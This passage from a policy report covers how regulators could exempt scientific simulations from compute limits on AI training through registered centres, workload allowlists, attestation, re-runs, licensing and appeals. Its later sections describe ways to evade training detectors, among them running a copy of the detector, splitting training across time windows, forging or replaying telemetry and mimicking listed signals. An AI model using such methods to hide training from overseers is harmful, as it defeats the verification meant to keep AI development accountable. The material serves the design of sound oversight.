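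Auditors would also need to check that the job log is true. They could examine every job above 280,000 chip-hours, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP under the same cautious assumptions. The centre has room for at most 750 such jobs a year, and reviewing them at two hours each would take about 1,500 staff hours. To stay below that threshold, someone would have to split a 10²⁵ FLOP run into at least 11 jobs. If auditors also examined a random 20% of the smaller jobs, they would have a 91% chance of examining at least one of the 11 (1 − 0.8¹¹). They would still have to recognise it as training, perhaps by running part of the program again. The monsoon simulation, at 123,000 chip-hours, would have a one-in-five chance of such a check, which would happen after it had finished.

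#### Why monitoring should continue

Audits alone would be too slow, because the centre could finish a forbidden run in 12 days at 40% utilisation. Aarne and Petrie distinguish hardware that only provides evidence about what a chip did from hardware that also enforces rules. An exemption can use the same distinction by leaving the detector on but disconnecting it from the throttle.

A meter on the building's supply may be enough for this. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues needed only two power readings a second to detect undisguised training reliably. At an exempt centre, an alarm would go to the auditors, who would ask what was running. If they took a day to find out, a real violator would complete 8% to 21% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A regulator could accept that delay more easily than a year with no monitoring. Metering exempt centres would avoid the gap in the earlier example of 100,000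 jobs, where a full exemption left a quarter of the reportable runs unmonitored.

The centre would still get wrong flags, which would take up staff time but not slow any research. When the centre registers, auditors could record its main programs for the detector.

For the same reason, a flag, a gap in the logs after a crash, or an unreported small neural network should not be enough to end the exemption. The centre should have a chance to explain any discrepancy before it loses its status, and jobs already running should finish unless auditors find evidence of a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Applying that rule here would stop a single official from ending an exemption. The law should also say that only a breach can end an exemption, since the US government has withdrawn validated end-user status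 for policy reasons.

### When a centre also trains AI

Few large centres do only simulation. Messer writes that scientific computing facilities run a much wider variety of programs than AI training sites do, and he lists AI among them, alongside fluid dynamics, Earth system models, molecular dynamics, cosmology and quantum chemistry. A critic could fairly ask why a facility that trains neural networks every day should be exempt from a rule about training them.

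Under the terms above, a job's purpose matters only once the job is large. The climate centre's rainfall network used about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it would need no report. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would need one wherever it took place, and the exemption would not permit a run above the legal limit. A centre could therefore mix small scientific and AI jobs freely, but a team would still need approval for a very large scientific model.

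Regulators might prefer to separate the two kinds of work physically. Under the draft treaty, governments should avoid keeping AI chips beside other computing hardware, because a mixture is harder to verify. But scientific supercomputers often combine GPUs with ordinary processors, and some simulations use both at once. Scher and colleagues accept in their own commentary that separation isn't strictly necessary and may cause more inconvenience than monitoring a mixed site.

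### Who might be left out

Registration could favour established institutions. A national laboratory already has security staff and detailed job records, while a new university centre may have one administrator. Centres just above the size limit are the most exposed, because they lose the automatic exemption but lack the resources for the paperwork. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or cheap shared facilities to persuade academic owners to move their chips into large data centres. This would spread the cost of compliance, but researchers would lose some control over their machines.

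It would be better to base a site's duties on how much computing it could do. Even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 100 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a site would need only an entry in a register and an occasional visit. Chip-hour audits could begin at sites able to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP limit within a year, which on the same assumptions means about 320 H100s. A new centre should also be able to register on its first day and keep its status if the first audit goes well, because requiring years of good conduct would shut it out.

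The exemption would not cover scientists who rent chips in a commercial data centre full of AI developers, because it belongs to the owner of the building and such a data centre would not qualify. A researcher who runs the monsoon simulation there could be throttled, even though the same code would be safe from throttling at a registered centre.

A regulator could instead let a university register an account with a cloud company. Ansari notes that these companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network connections and power use. They could warn a regulator when a customer's total chip-hours reach some fraction of the training limit, without seeing the customer's code or data. The university would accept a cap on its chip-hours, and the company would not throttle the account below that cap. The main weakness is that each company sees only its own records, so a dishonest customer could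 open accounts with several. Somebody would have to add up each registered user's totals across companies. A power meter on the whole building would not help, because it can't separate one customer's use from another's.

An international agreement would also need to settle who chooses the exempt sites. A government that could choose its own might describe a military data centre as a weather service. Barnett suggests that governments may have many chips in sensitive military sites and may be unwilling to let anyone track them. A national cap on exempt capacity, similar to the one for nuclear material, would not solve this, because any cap high enough for one 24,000-chip research centre would also let a government reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days.

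The exemption proposed here lifts only automatic throttling, so a government would gain little by mislabelling a site if foreign inspectors could still read its power meter and audit its jobs. The draft treaty allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, so a government might claim both that a centre is harmless because it does science and that inspectors must stay out for security reasons. An agreement could still allow special security arrangements for a site that keeps inspectors out, but it should not also give that site a scientific exemption.

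Other governments would also need a way to challenge a registration. The draft treaty initially gives control to a council of the United States and China. The council can act only when both countries agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore protect a doubtful site of its own, or block an honest centre in Brazil or India, whose governments would have no vote. A panel of members from several countries that decides by majority and publishes its reasons would be fairer to scientists, though the two countries with the most chips might not accept it.

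## Approving declared workloads in advance

A registered-facility exemption does not help a chemist who rents chips in a commercial data centre. A declared-workload allowlist could help her, because it protects an approved job wherever it runs. The main difficulty is checking that the chips are running the approved job.

### One job from declaration to audit

Suppose the chemist wants to simulate how a possible drug binds to an enzyme, using a molecular dynamics program on 64 H100s for 12 days. That is 18,432 chip-hours. Even at the chips' peak half-precision speed, the job would perform only 6.6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. No published proposal sets out a full procedure for approving such a job, but parts of several can be combined to make one.

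The chemist first declares her program, her input files, the number of chips and the running time. For each file she supplies a hash, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly require a developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP to provide all the code and data and an estimate of the operations. It would also let the treaty body approve small modifications in advance, so the developer would only have to report them. A similar allowance would let the chemist change the simulated temperature without a new application.

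A regulator then approves the declaration. In the strictest version Scher and Thiergart describe, chips would run only workloads that a regulator had individually approved. They also describe a looser system in which the regulator issues licences for a period of time or an amount of computing, and renews them if the records look right. Both systems need secure hardware that is still years away. An allowlist that only changes how officials respond to flags needs no new hardware, and unlisted jobs can still run, though without its protection.

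When the job starts, the hardware can attest to what it has loaded. On current equipment, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote checker can verify it. Intel's processors do this for the virtual machine, the isolated software environment in which the chemist's program runs. NVIDIA's GPUs produce a separate report.

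According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU's report identifies the chip's firmware and driver, which the checker compares with a "golden list" of allowed values. The report would not identify the drug simulation, so the Intel processor would have to measure the molecular dynamics program. Even then, the signature covers what the machine loaded at launch, not what it did for the next 12 days. Ansari cites a judgement that this technology cannot yet verify workloads in detail unless somebody looks at the customer's code or data.

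In April 2026, Ansari also considered the lack of support for multi-GPU jobs the main limitation. The Blackwell study, from August, describes systems that encrypt the links between their GPUs, so this problem is shrinking. The chemist's 64 chips would probably occupy eight servers, each with its own attestation.

While the simulation runs, the cloud company compares its telemetry with the declaration. Large discrepancies, such as 640 chips in use instead of 64, are easy to see. Finer comparisons need a recording of how the program normally behaves.

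Afterwards, a verifier can rerun part of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe this mainly for AI training but note that it can also distinguish AI from other computing. Suppose the chemist saves the state of her simulation every hour. The verifier picks five of the 288 hours at random, reruns the declared program from the saved state at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved state. If a quarter of the hours had gone to something else, the verifier would have a 76% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁵).

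Those five checks would use 320 chip-hours, or 1.7% of the job. If the chemist saved the state only every six hours, five checks would be about as likely to catch a problem but would use more than 10% of the job's chip-hours. Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess in *Part II*, the technical companion to their study of treaties, that an added cost becomes a significant burden for AI developers at about 1–2%, or 5% if regulation requires it. Frequent saving would keep the checks below 5%.

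Molecular dynamics makes the comparison harder. GPUs often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly, and the motion of the atoms magnifies the difference, so two runs of the same simulation can soon have their atoms in different places. The verifier could use settings that make the program exactly repeatable, though these often slow it down. Otherwise it would have to compare very short stretches of the simulation, or averages such as temperature and energy, which are weaker evidence.

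Finally, the company's compute accounting should show 18,432 chip-hours for this job, and show that the chips were doing other declared work or sitting idle the rest of the time. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose that secure processors issue signed "receipts" for the work they observe. An operator that runs only simulations could combine a month's receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work, and the processors could also confirm any idle time. For a scientific centre, this statement would clear the whole site without revealing anyone's research.

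Even when a verifier counts the hours a chip runs, the chip may do more arithmetic in that time than the declared job requires. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A verifier who knows only the hours cannot tell whether the extra arithmetic is legitimate repetition or undeclared work.

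These steps could not all begin at once. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that registries of chip use could be ready in under a year, recorded telemetry patterns in under two years, and partial re-running in one to five years. An early allowlist would therefore depend mostly on job records and honest declarations.

### Four things a list could contain

| Entry on the list | Effort for scientists | What it proves | How it fails |
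|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | New approval after every change | The machine loaded this code | A bug fix ends the protection, and a general-purpose program can do almost anything |
| Signed container | Little, if somebody else maintains it | The machine loaded this set of software | It may not cover scripts and inputs that users add |
| Peer-reviewed project | Almost none where review already exists | Experts found the research worthwhile and gave it a computing budget | It doesn't show what ran |
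| Pattern of telemetry | Recordings of each program on several days | The chips behaved as they did in the recordings | New inputs can look undeclared, and different work can look alike |

In Scher and Thiergart's version of an exact-program list, chips would run only approved code. An international authority would certify an operation, such as running a named language model on a particular type of server, and issue the GPU code for it. This might suit a company that runs one chatbot all year. But a molecular dynamics program has to be compiled for each machine, and a new compiler produces a file with a different hash even if the science is unchanged.

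An exact match also may not show what a workload is doing. Many scientists write their analysis in Python, and the interpreter that runs their scripts is the same file whether they are simulating an enzyme or training a neural network. An allowlist entry for the interpreter would mean little unless it also covered the scripts.

A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The program's developers could submit one container for approval, and hundreds of chemists could then use it without applying individually. A signed container that accepted only a description of the molecules to simulate would be good evidence of what the user ran. But some molecular dynamics programs now use neural networks to calculate the forces between atoms, so their containers include machine-learning software. The signature on such a container would not show whether the user ran a network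 or trained one.

National supercomputing centres commonly award time through peer review, and applicants already describe their science, their programs and the chip-hours they need. A regulator could accept the award as advance approval. This is the only entry in the table that records a purpose, so it would also fit a rule with a purpose test, like the EU AI Act's. However, reviewers judge whether the research deserves computing time and are not asked to check what later runs under the project's account.

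The computing budget may be more useful to a regulator than the reviewers' opinion. A project with 50,000 chip-hours has less than 2% of the 2.8 million needed for 10²⁵ FLOP, even on an auditor's cautious assumptions. A chemist who pays for cloud chips from her own grant also has a budget, but no committee has reviewed her use of the chips, so she would need another way onto the list.

### Listing a pattern of telemetry

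Kimpson appears to have run the first test of a pattern-based list using a sensor outside the chip. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while a small language model generated answers, processed prompts or sat idle. He used only these declared activities to build a detector that flagged anything unlike them. On a separate day, it caught all 188 scored training episodes hidden in declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

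The same detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson counts these alarms as correct, because an alarm means that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. A pattern-based list would therefore flag nearly every simulation that nobody had recorded, while a training detector flags only the simulations that resemble training.

The recordings have to cover several days as well. Kimpson built a reference from ten short samples of a single run, and it flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. The full reference, recorded over several days, flagged 0.6% of that activity on the test day.

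The effort of recording declared work could grow quickly at a real centre. Kimpson's reference recordings lasted about 14 minutes each. At that length, recording 300 programs on four days each would take 280 hours. He recommends that the verifier control the recordings, so an inspector might spend seven working weeks supervising them. A simulation of 50,000 atoms on eight chips may draw power quite differently from one of 5 million atoms on 64, and each might need its own recordings. Kimpson used only one chip and did not test how the effort grows with the number of declared activities.

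A program missing from the reference causes obvious alarms, but Kimpson also found that a faulty or corrupted reference could make the detector miss hidden training without raising any. A verifier should therefore test the detector regularly with known training runs, and not treat a month without alarms as evidence that it works.

### Known harmless signals

A list can also contain individual signals rather than a program's whole pattern. Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector looks for a repeating cycle in a building's power supply, suggest that a verifier list the known harmless signals for each facility. They take the idea from physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. These physicists catalogue the frequencies at which their own equipment produces noise and discard any candidate signal that matches one.

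At a data centre, the list might include the oscillation caused by a GPU's power management and any rhythm that the monsoon simulation's radiation calculations produce. Scientists would have to do very little, since the verifier could measure a signal once and ignore it from then on.

Kimpson and colleagues raise two objections to their own suggestion. Somebody needs access to the facility to measure its equipment, and an operator who knows the list could make training resemble a listed signal. Access should be easy to arrange at a centre that wants the protection. Imitation is the more serious problem. Physicists who compare gravitational-wave signals with a catalogue don't face it, because no one is shaping those signals to match the catalogue.

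Long lists also narrow the range the detector can search. That range runs from 0.3 to 1.7 repetitions a second, so if each entry excluded a band 0.1 wide, seven non-overlapping entries would remove half of it. A regulator could limit the loss by tying each entry to a declared job. The detector would then ignore the monsoon signal only during the ten days of that simulation, and only at about the strength expected from 512 chips.

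Kimpson and colleagues also propose setting the detector's threshold from the facility's own power records, taken when no training was running. This would reduce wrong flags without a list of approved workloads. But at a centre with many rhythmic simulations, it would probably make real training harder to detect at all times.

### Checking memory against the declaration

The second processor in the proposed flexHEG device could monitor a job more directly. In Petrie and Aarne's simplest design, it would copy the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. In a later audit, the chemist would hand over the full copies, with the code and inputs that explain how one led to the next. For her simulation, the copies would contain the atoms' positions and velocities. This is strong evidence, but it takes up skilled engineers' time and reveals the molecule.

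Software could do the comparison if the program declared its operations in a standard form. A program that always performs the same sequence of operations can declare it before starting. Molecular dynamics programs make some decisions as they run, such as when to rebuild the list of neighbouring atoms, so they would have to declare each operation as it happened. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of these declarations would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or about 660 gigabytes for the chemist's job.

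That estimate assumes ten kernels a second, which is reasonable for the large operations in AI training. Molecular dynamics works in much smaller steps and might launch 5,000 kernels a second, so the log would reach about 330 terabytes before compression. It should compress well because most steps repeat the same kernels, but designers would have to plan for science as well as AI. Petrie and colleagues expect that putting every workload into a form the device can check may be difficult and unnecessarily restrictive, and they suggest exempting small clusters partly for this reason.

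Approval could also exempt a simulation from limits on connection speed between chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chemist's job would fit inside one group, but the monsoon simulation needs 512 chips, so it would depend on the slow connections and slow down badly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could lift such a limit for a trusted workload signed by a regulator. Their example is an AI model known to be safe, but the device could also lift the limit for a signed climate model.

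### What the draft treaty would approve

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes an "AI Technique Whitelist" and allows exceptions for particular activities. Both are for approving AI training, so neither would cover the chemist's simulation.

Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only training methods on the whitelist. Inspectors from the United States and China must check the code at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. A protein model trained on 256 H100s for 20 days would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would need this approval. A biologist who invented a better way to train it would have to wait for the treaty body to list her method before using it.

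The exceptions can cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. They can allow supervised training above the general ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The protein model might qualify as medical technology. Under the draft, AI research for specific applications, including drug discovery and climate modelling, is also "permitted and encouraged", but this only lifts the draft's restrictions on research, and the chips remain under monitoring.

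The draft provides for verifying ordinary simulations but not for approving them in advance. Operators may have to declare what their chips are running, and the treaty body can have declared work re-run. It can also restrict the numerical precision of chips to separate AI from other computing. A restriction to 64-bit arithmetic would suit older climate codes, but a program that had moved to 32 bits could lose about half its speed on an H100. Adding simulations to the list of what the treaty body can approve would avoid that slowdown, and the reporting procedure for training runs already provides most of the form.

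### Code that changes every day

Research software changes constantly. If a doctoral student changed her program on 200 days a year and an official spent two hours reviewing each version, reviewing her work alone would take 400 staff hours a year, and she would spend much of her time waiting for approval.

Most of those versions never need approval, because she tests them on small runs. Eight H100s running for an hour at 40% utilisation perform about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold. A regulator could ignore runs below a set size and ask for a declaration only when she starts a long run on many chips.

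For larger runs, the regulator could approve a class of code instead of a specific version. The entry might cover any molecular dynamics program that trains no neural network, up to 100,000 chip-hours a year for each project. If someone misused the whole allowance for training, the run would reach less than 4% of 10²⁵ FLOP, even on the auditor's cautious assumptions. The regulator would no longer know which version had run, but that would matter little at this size. The same allowance would be more than a third of the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would have to be lower under that treaty. The regulator would also have to add up the allowances of related projects.

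Class approval would also help the programs most likely to be wrongly flagged, which are those that scientists have recently rewritten for AI chips. These programs also change most often, so a list of exact programs would tend to miss them and protect the old, stable ones that need it least.

### Work that is secret or proprietary

The chemist's partner may be a drug company that won't reveal its molecule before filing a patent. Scher and Thiergart, who have rival governments in mind, consider the need for access to code a major drawback of re-running work, and they call a data centre that all parties trust "a tall order". A university and its own national regulator start with more trust, so an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement might be enough.

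Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to reveal less. The logs could stay on the machine, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and be opened only after an incident. The regulator could receive them after a delay, by which time the company might have its patent. Or a language model running on the user's own hardware could read the logs, so they wouldn't have to be sent elsewhere.

They also suggest that a user who gets a wrong flag and doesn't want to reveal the real job could reproduce the flag with a small, harmless example. The chemist might run her program on a well-known protein and show that the detector flags that too. This would prove that harmless use of the program can trigger the flag, though not that her own run was harmless. An official might reasonably accept this evidence for a 64-chip job and ask for more for a job a hundred times as large.

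Some owners will declare nothing to an outsider. A weapons laboratory is unlikely to submit its simulation codes to any list, let alone an international one. The draft treaty provides for lighter access to sensitive sites, with more automated checks, and this may be the most that such an owner would accept.

### An approved name on other work

The strongest reason for a regulator to distrust allowlists is that a user could run unapproved work under an approved label, and no type of entry removes this risk completely. The best protection is to compare several independent records of the same job. Petrie and Aarne point out that a dishonest user may struggle to keep complicated claims consistent across different sources of data. A regulator that keeps old logs can also re-examine them with better detectors, and could discover a false declaration years later.

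How much checking a job warrants depends on how much computing a false label could hide. The chemist's job could hide less than 1% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a container, a cap on chip-hours and an occasional re-run seem ample. The monsoon simulation could hide somewhat more. A job that occupied a 24,000-chip machine for two weeks could reach the threshold, so a regulator would have good reason to insist on exact code, attestation and several re-runs.

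Honest users' jobs will also depart from their declarations. The chemist's simulation might take 14 days because a server failed, or she might notice something unexpected and extend it. Kimpson compares an alarm about undeclared work to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not in itself mean anyone has broken the agreement. An approval could include a margin, perhaps 25% more chip-hours than the user expects to need. If the job went past that, the regulator could let the simulation keep running while asking her why.

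## Human review before throttling and appeal afterwards

Exemptions and allowlists leave some jobs unprotected, and even an approved simulation can exceed its declared limits. When such a job is flagged, an official must decide whether to slow the machine running it. Under a sensible procedure, the official starts with the easiest checks and slows the machine only if they fail to explain the flag.

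Suppose a detector has wrongly flagged two jobs at a national centre with 24,000 H100s, under a law that bans unapproved training above 10²⁵ FLOP. One is a weather forecast that needs 4,000 chips for four hours and is due six hours after it starts. The other simulates ocean currents on 8,000 chips for 30 days.

### From flag to shutdown

Published designs contain most of the steps below, but none appears to combine them into a procedure for scientific users. Steps or parts of steps marked "inferred" fill gaps between those designs. The times would suit the ocean simulation.

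| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Time | What the user loses | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag | Detector | Telemetry or power readings | Minutes | Nothing | Published |
| 2. Check against scheduler records | Software | The job's owner, chips and running time | Minutes | Nothing | Inferred |
| 3. Question to the operator | Duty officer | The centre's explanation and job records | 8 hours | Some staff time | Published for governments, inferred for operators |
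| 4. Expert review | Two reviewers, one from scientific computing | Code, inputs, logs, perhaps a second sensor | 12 hours | Staff time and some confidentiality | Evidence published, reviewers inferred |
| 5. Supervised inspection | Senior official | A visit and a re-run of part of the job | 16 hours | Staff time and a little computing | Published |
| 6. Pause at a checkpoint | Two officials who did not raise the flag | Signs of training that nobody has explained | At most 24 hours | Waiting time, but no finished work | Pause published, the rest inferred |
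| 7. Graded throttling | The same two officials | Refusal to cooperate, or stronger signs of training | Review every day | Part of the chips' speed | Throttling published, the rest inferred |
| 8. Shutdown | Independent panel | Proof of a forbidden run | After a hearing, unless the run would finish first | The job, and perhaps use of the machine | Shutdown published, the rest inferred |

The second step could spare scientists most of the trouble. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, records who ran what and for how long. The forecast uses 16,000 chip-hours, about 0.6% of the 2.8 million that a forbidden run would need on an auditor's cautious assumptions, so software could let it finish without human review. The software would also have to add up related jobs, because a centre that ran this forecast every six hours would use 2.8 million chip-hours in about 44 days. The ocean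 simulation needs 5.8 million, so a person has to review its flag.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The drafters chose five days because the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI. Even five days is a third of the time that 8,000 chips would need to complete a forbidden run. A computing centre has its own logs to hand, so it should be able to answer within a working day.

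Reviewers may also want evidence that the operator can't falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could forge a chip's telemetry or replay readings from an approved job, whereas an auditor can own and control a probe on the power cable. The probe requires access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. It would help catch an operator who lies, but it might do little to clear an honest oceanographer. If her simulation draws power in the same rhythm as training, the probe's readings could lead to the same wrong flag. Her code, or a re-run of part of the job, would be better evidence.

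The draft treaty requires access to suspected sites within 24 hours and limits each country to 20 such inspections a year. Both the government that requests an inspection and the one that receives it must approve the inspectors. A domestic regulator could copy this rule and let a centre reject an inspector who works for a competing laboratory.

A pause comes before throttling in the table because a fresh checkpoint preserves the job's state for inspectors. If the ocean simulation stops for 24 hours and needs another hour to restart, it loses 200,000 chip-hours, or 3.5% of its total. Throttling is more useful when a dispute will last for days and the regulator wants to limit computing in the meantime.

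In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 at Princeton. Restricting parts of the chip's memory system slowed the calculations behind language-model inference by up to 80%. Most of the six small non-language-model programs slowed far less, but one that updates each point on a grid from its neighbours also slowed substantially under one of the restrictions. They tested no full scientific application and no AI training, and they left detection to others.

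A wrong flag would do less harm if the throttle slowed training much more than simulation. But climate codes rewritten for AI chips are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and they may also depend heavily on the memory that such a throttle restricts.

### What happens when nobody acts

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless someone renews its permission to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them.

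1. The regulator signs a small file, the licence, for one particular chip. The file allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work, and has an identifying number so that nobody can use it twice.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts down the cycles as it works.
3. At zero, the chip halts and looks in its memory for another licence.
4. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more and refuses to do any computation.

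The regulator can stop a chip by not issuing the next licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button".

Under the alternative, report-and-review, a detector reports a suspicious job and the chips keep running until someone orders otherwise. A slow regulator then delays its own enforcement instead of the scientist's work, which it would hold up under offline licensing.

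Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles a second, the speed at which it reaches its rated 989 trillion operations a second, would use these up in 6.3 days. Suppose the regulator withholds new licences from the chips running a flagged job until a reviewer clears it, and those chips hold no spare licences.

The forecast would then depend on when its licences expire. If all 4,000 expire together, the chance of that happening during the four-hour run is only 2.6%. If the expiry times are spread evenly, about 105 licences will expire during the run, and losing even one chip could stop the whole job. Under report-and-review, the forecast would arrive on time and reviewers could examine it afterwards.

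The ocean simulation would need five licences for each of its 8,000 chips, or 40,000 in all. If the detector flagged the simulation on the second day and nobody read the flag, the simulation would stop within about a week. Report-and-review would let it finish, but also let a real training run of the same size reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days if nobody intervened.

Petrie suggests that chips could store several licences to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but warns that owners might stockpile them. He suggests that regulators ask for proof of use before issuing more. The right number of spare licences depends on the size of the site. On cautious assumptions, a 30-day supply would let the smaller climate centre, with its 2,000 chips, complete about half of a forbidden run. A developer with 100,000 chips could complete a whole run in little more than a day.

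Honest users could also lose licences by accident. In Petrie's basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence. To deter tampering, the chip would compare several meters and might discard the rest of its licence if they disagreed, so a faulty meter could stop a simulation. Petrie adds that regulators could delay licences more widely if they found very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system. Such a delay could stop unrelated scientific work, such as an ocean simulation.

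O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a chip without a licence runs at reduced capacity. This would still be too harsh for the forecast. If its chips dropped to half speed after one hour, the remaining three hours of work would take six, and the forecast would be an hour late.

A fairer default would depend on who failed to act. If the regulator missed its deadline, the job would continue, much as the EU's amended AI Act treats an authority's silence as approval for some tests. If the operator ignored a question, the regulator could pause the job at its next checkpoint. The forecast would be allowed to finish in either case, because it could do little forbidden training in four hours.

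### Emergency powers in the draft treaty

The draft treaty more often halts training before reviewing it. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty's technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until the body considers them safe to continue, with no time limit. A government that discovers a training run above the legal limits must halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft doesn't specify how certain the government must be that the job is training.

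The draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, which could also end a site's simulations. Barnett treats switching chips off as a last resort because it ends the economic benefits of running existing AI systems.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the cluster-size limit, the limits on training and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's council approves it.

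Many simulations finish in less than thirty days, which is a short time for a treaty. The monsoon simulation performs about 1.7 × 10²³ operations in ten days at 40% utilisation. If a detector mistook it for training, it would look like an unapproved run below the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the head of the technical body then lowered the ban to 10²³ FLOP, the simulation would appear to be on course to exceed it, and its government might halt the run. A transitional rule could prevent this by letting jobs already under way continue until a reviewer had examined them.

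### What a fair appeal needs

Suppose the regulator pauses the ocean simulation on its twelfth day and the oceanographer wants to contest the decision. The draft treaty's dispute procedure would help little, because only governments can use it and it mainly covers complaints about other governments. A university in Brazil would have to persuade its government to take up the case.

The regulator should notify both the centre and the researcher, before the chips slow down if possible, because an error message from an unlicensed chip would not explain why the regulator had refused a licence. The notice should give reasons that the researcher can answer with evidence, though explaining the decision may conflict with the regulator's wish to keep its detector secret. She also needs her own right to appeal, because if she rents chips from a cloud company, the company may not want a dispute with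 its regulator over one small customer.

Somebody who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, with advice from a specialist in scientific computing. US licence appeals, by contrast, go to the head of the agency that refused the licence. Petrie thinks chip manufacturers should not decide on licences, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. A regulator has an incentive to refuse, because it would take the blame for a training run it failed to catch.

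Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that a thief with one regulator's key could not create valid licences. But if every regulator had to sign, any one of them could stop a scientist by refusing. Requiring two signatures out of three would avoid this. Requiring several signatures on a direct order to stop a job would protect the scientist, because no single regulator could issue the order alone.

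An appeal over a paused job needs a decision within about a day, and the job should restart if the panel misses that deadline. The six-month wait for reassessment under the EU AI Act would be far too long here.

The job should normally keep running during an appeal, unless it could reach the legal limit before the panel decides. To reduce the risk, the regulator could require the centre to hold back the job's output until the panel's decision. The delay would do the oceanographer little harm, but a developer who was secretly training a model would be unable to use it. The regulator would also have to block or monitor outgoing traffic, because the developer could otherwise copy the model out quickly. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in under half an hour. The forecast could not wait for an appeal,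 but its output is small enough for an official to check quickly and release.

A successful appeal should also restore the lost computing time. If the centre gave the oceanographer another 200,000 chip-hours on the same machine, other scientists would lose them. The regulator would do better to keep a reserve of computing time or buy it elsewhere. Extra time cannot make up for a missed weather forecast, so time-critical jobs need protection before any interruption.

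### Explaining a flag without giving away the detector

A scientist needs to know why a detector flagged her job, but the same explanation could help someone else hide training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the detector's details. In their last round of tests, one attacker ran a copy of the detector alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 30%. Another placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each.

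Such methods evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time. After the researchers added examples of these methods, the new detector caught all the disguises it had learned from and 43% to 87% of cases involving an unfamiliar disguise of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari compare the situation to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that keeping a detector secret would deter someone who cannot risk being caught, since that person could not safely test a disguise in advance. But they think a detector would be hard to keep secret from a hostile state, and that secrecy would not work for agreements whose members need to inspect the mechanism themselves.

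Researchers already publish a lot about their detectors. Rahman and Tajdari have released their detector and invite others to try to defeat it. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings and the 30 features their detector uses. The disguises they tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who understood the detector would lose a lot of speed by evading it. A regulator can therefore explain its general method fairly safely. Releasing the exact detector in current use, including its thresholds, is much riskier because a violator could privately test disguises on a copy.

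| Possible answer | What the scientist gets | What a violator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasons | The chips, the times and the kind of resemblance to training | Little beyond published research | The reasons may be too vague to dispute |
| Cleared expert | Somebody who can examine the detector for her | Nothing, if the expert keeps the details secret | She has to trust the expert's judgement |
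| Neutral testing | The detector's verdict on her program | One verdict per test | Repeated tests could help to improve a disguise |
| Publishing retired detectors | Full details of an old version | A lot, if the new version is similar | The details come too late for a running job |
| Publishing everything | Full details of the current version | Everything | A violator can test disguises privately |

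The best choice depends on what the scientist wants to prove. To clear the ocean simulation, she needs to show that it isn't AI training. She can do that with her code, her input files and a re-run of a few hours, without learning anything about the detector. The regulator only needs to give her general reasons, for example that the power of these 8,000 chips rose and fell about once a second between two and five in the morning. She could then explain that her program exchanges data at that rate, and the regulator would not have revealed its window length or threshold.

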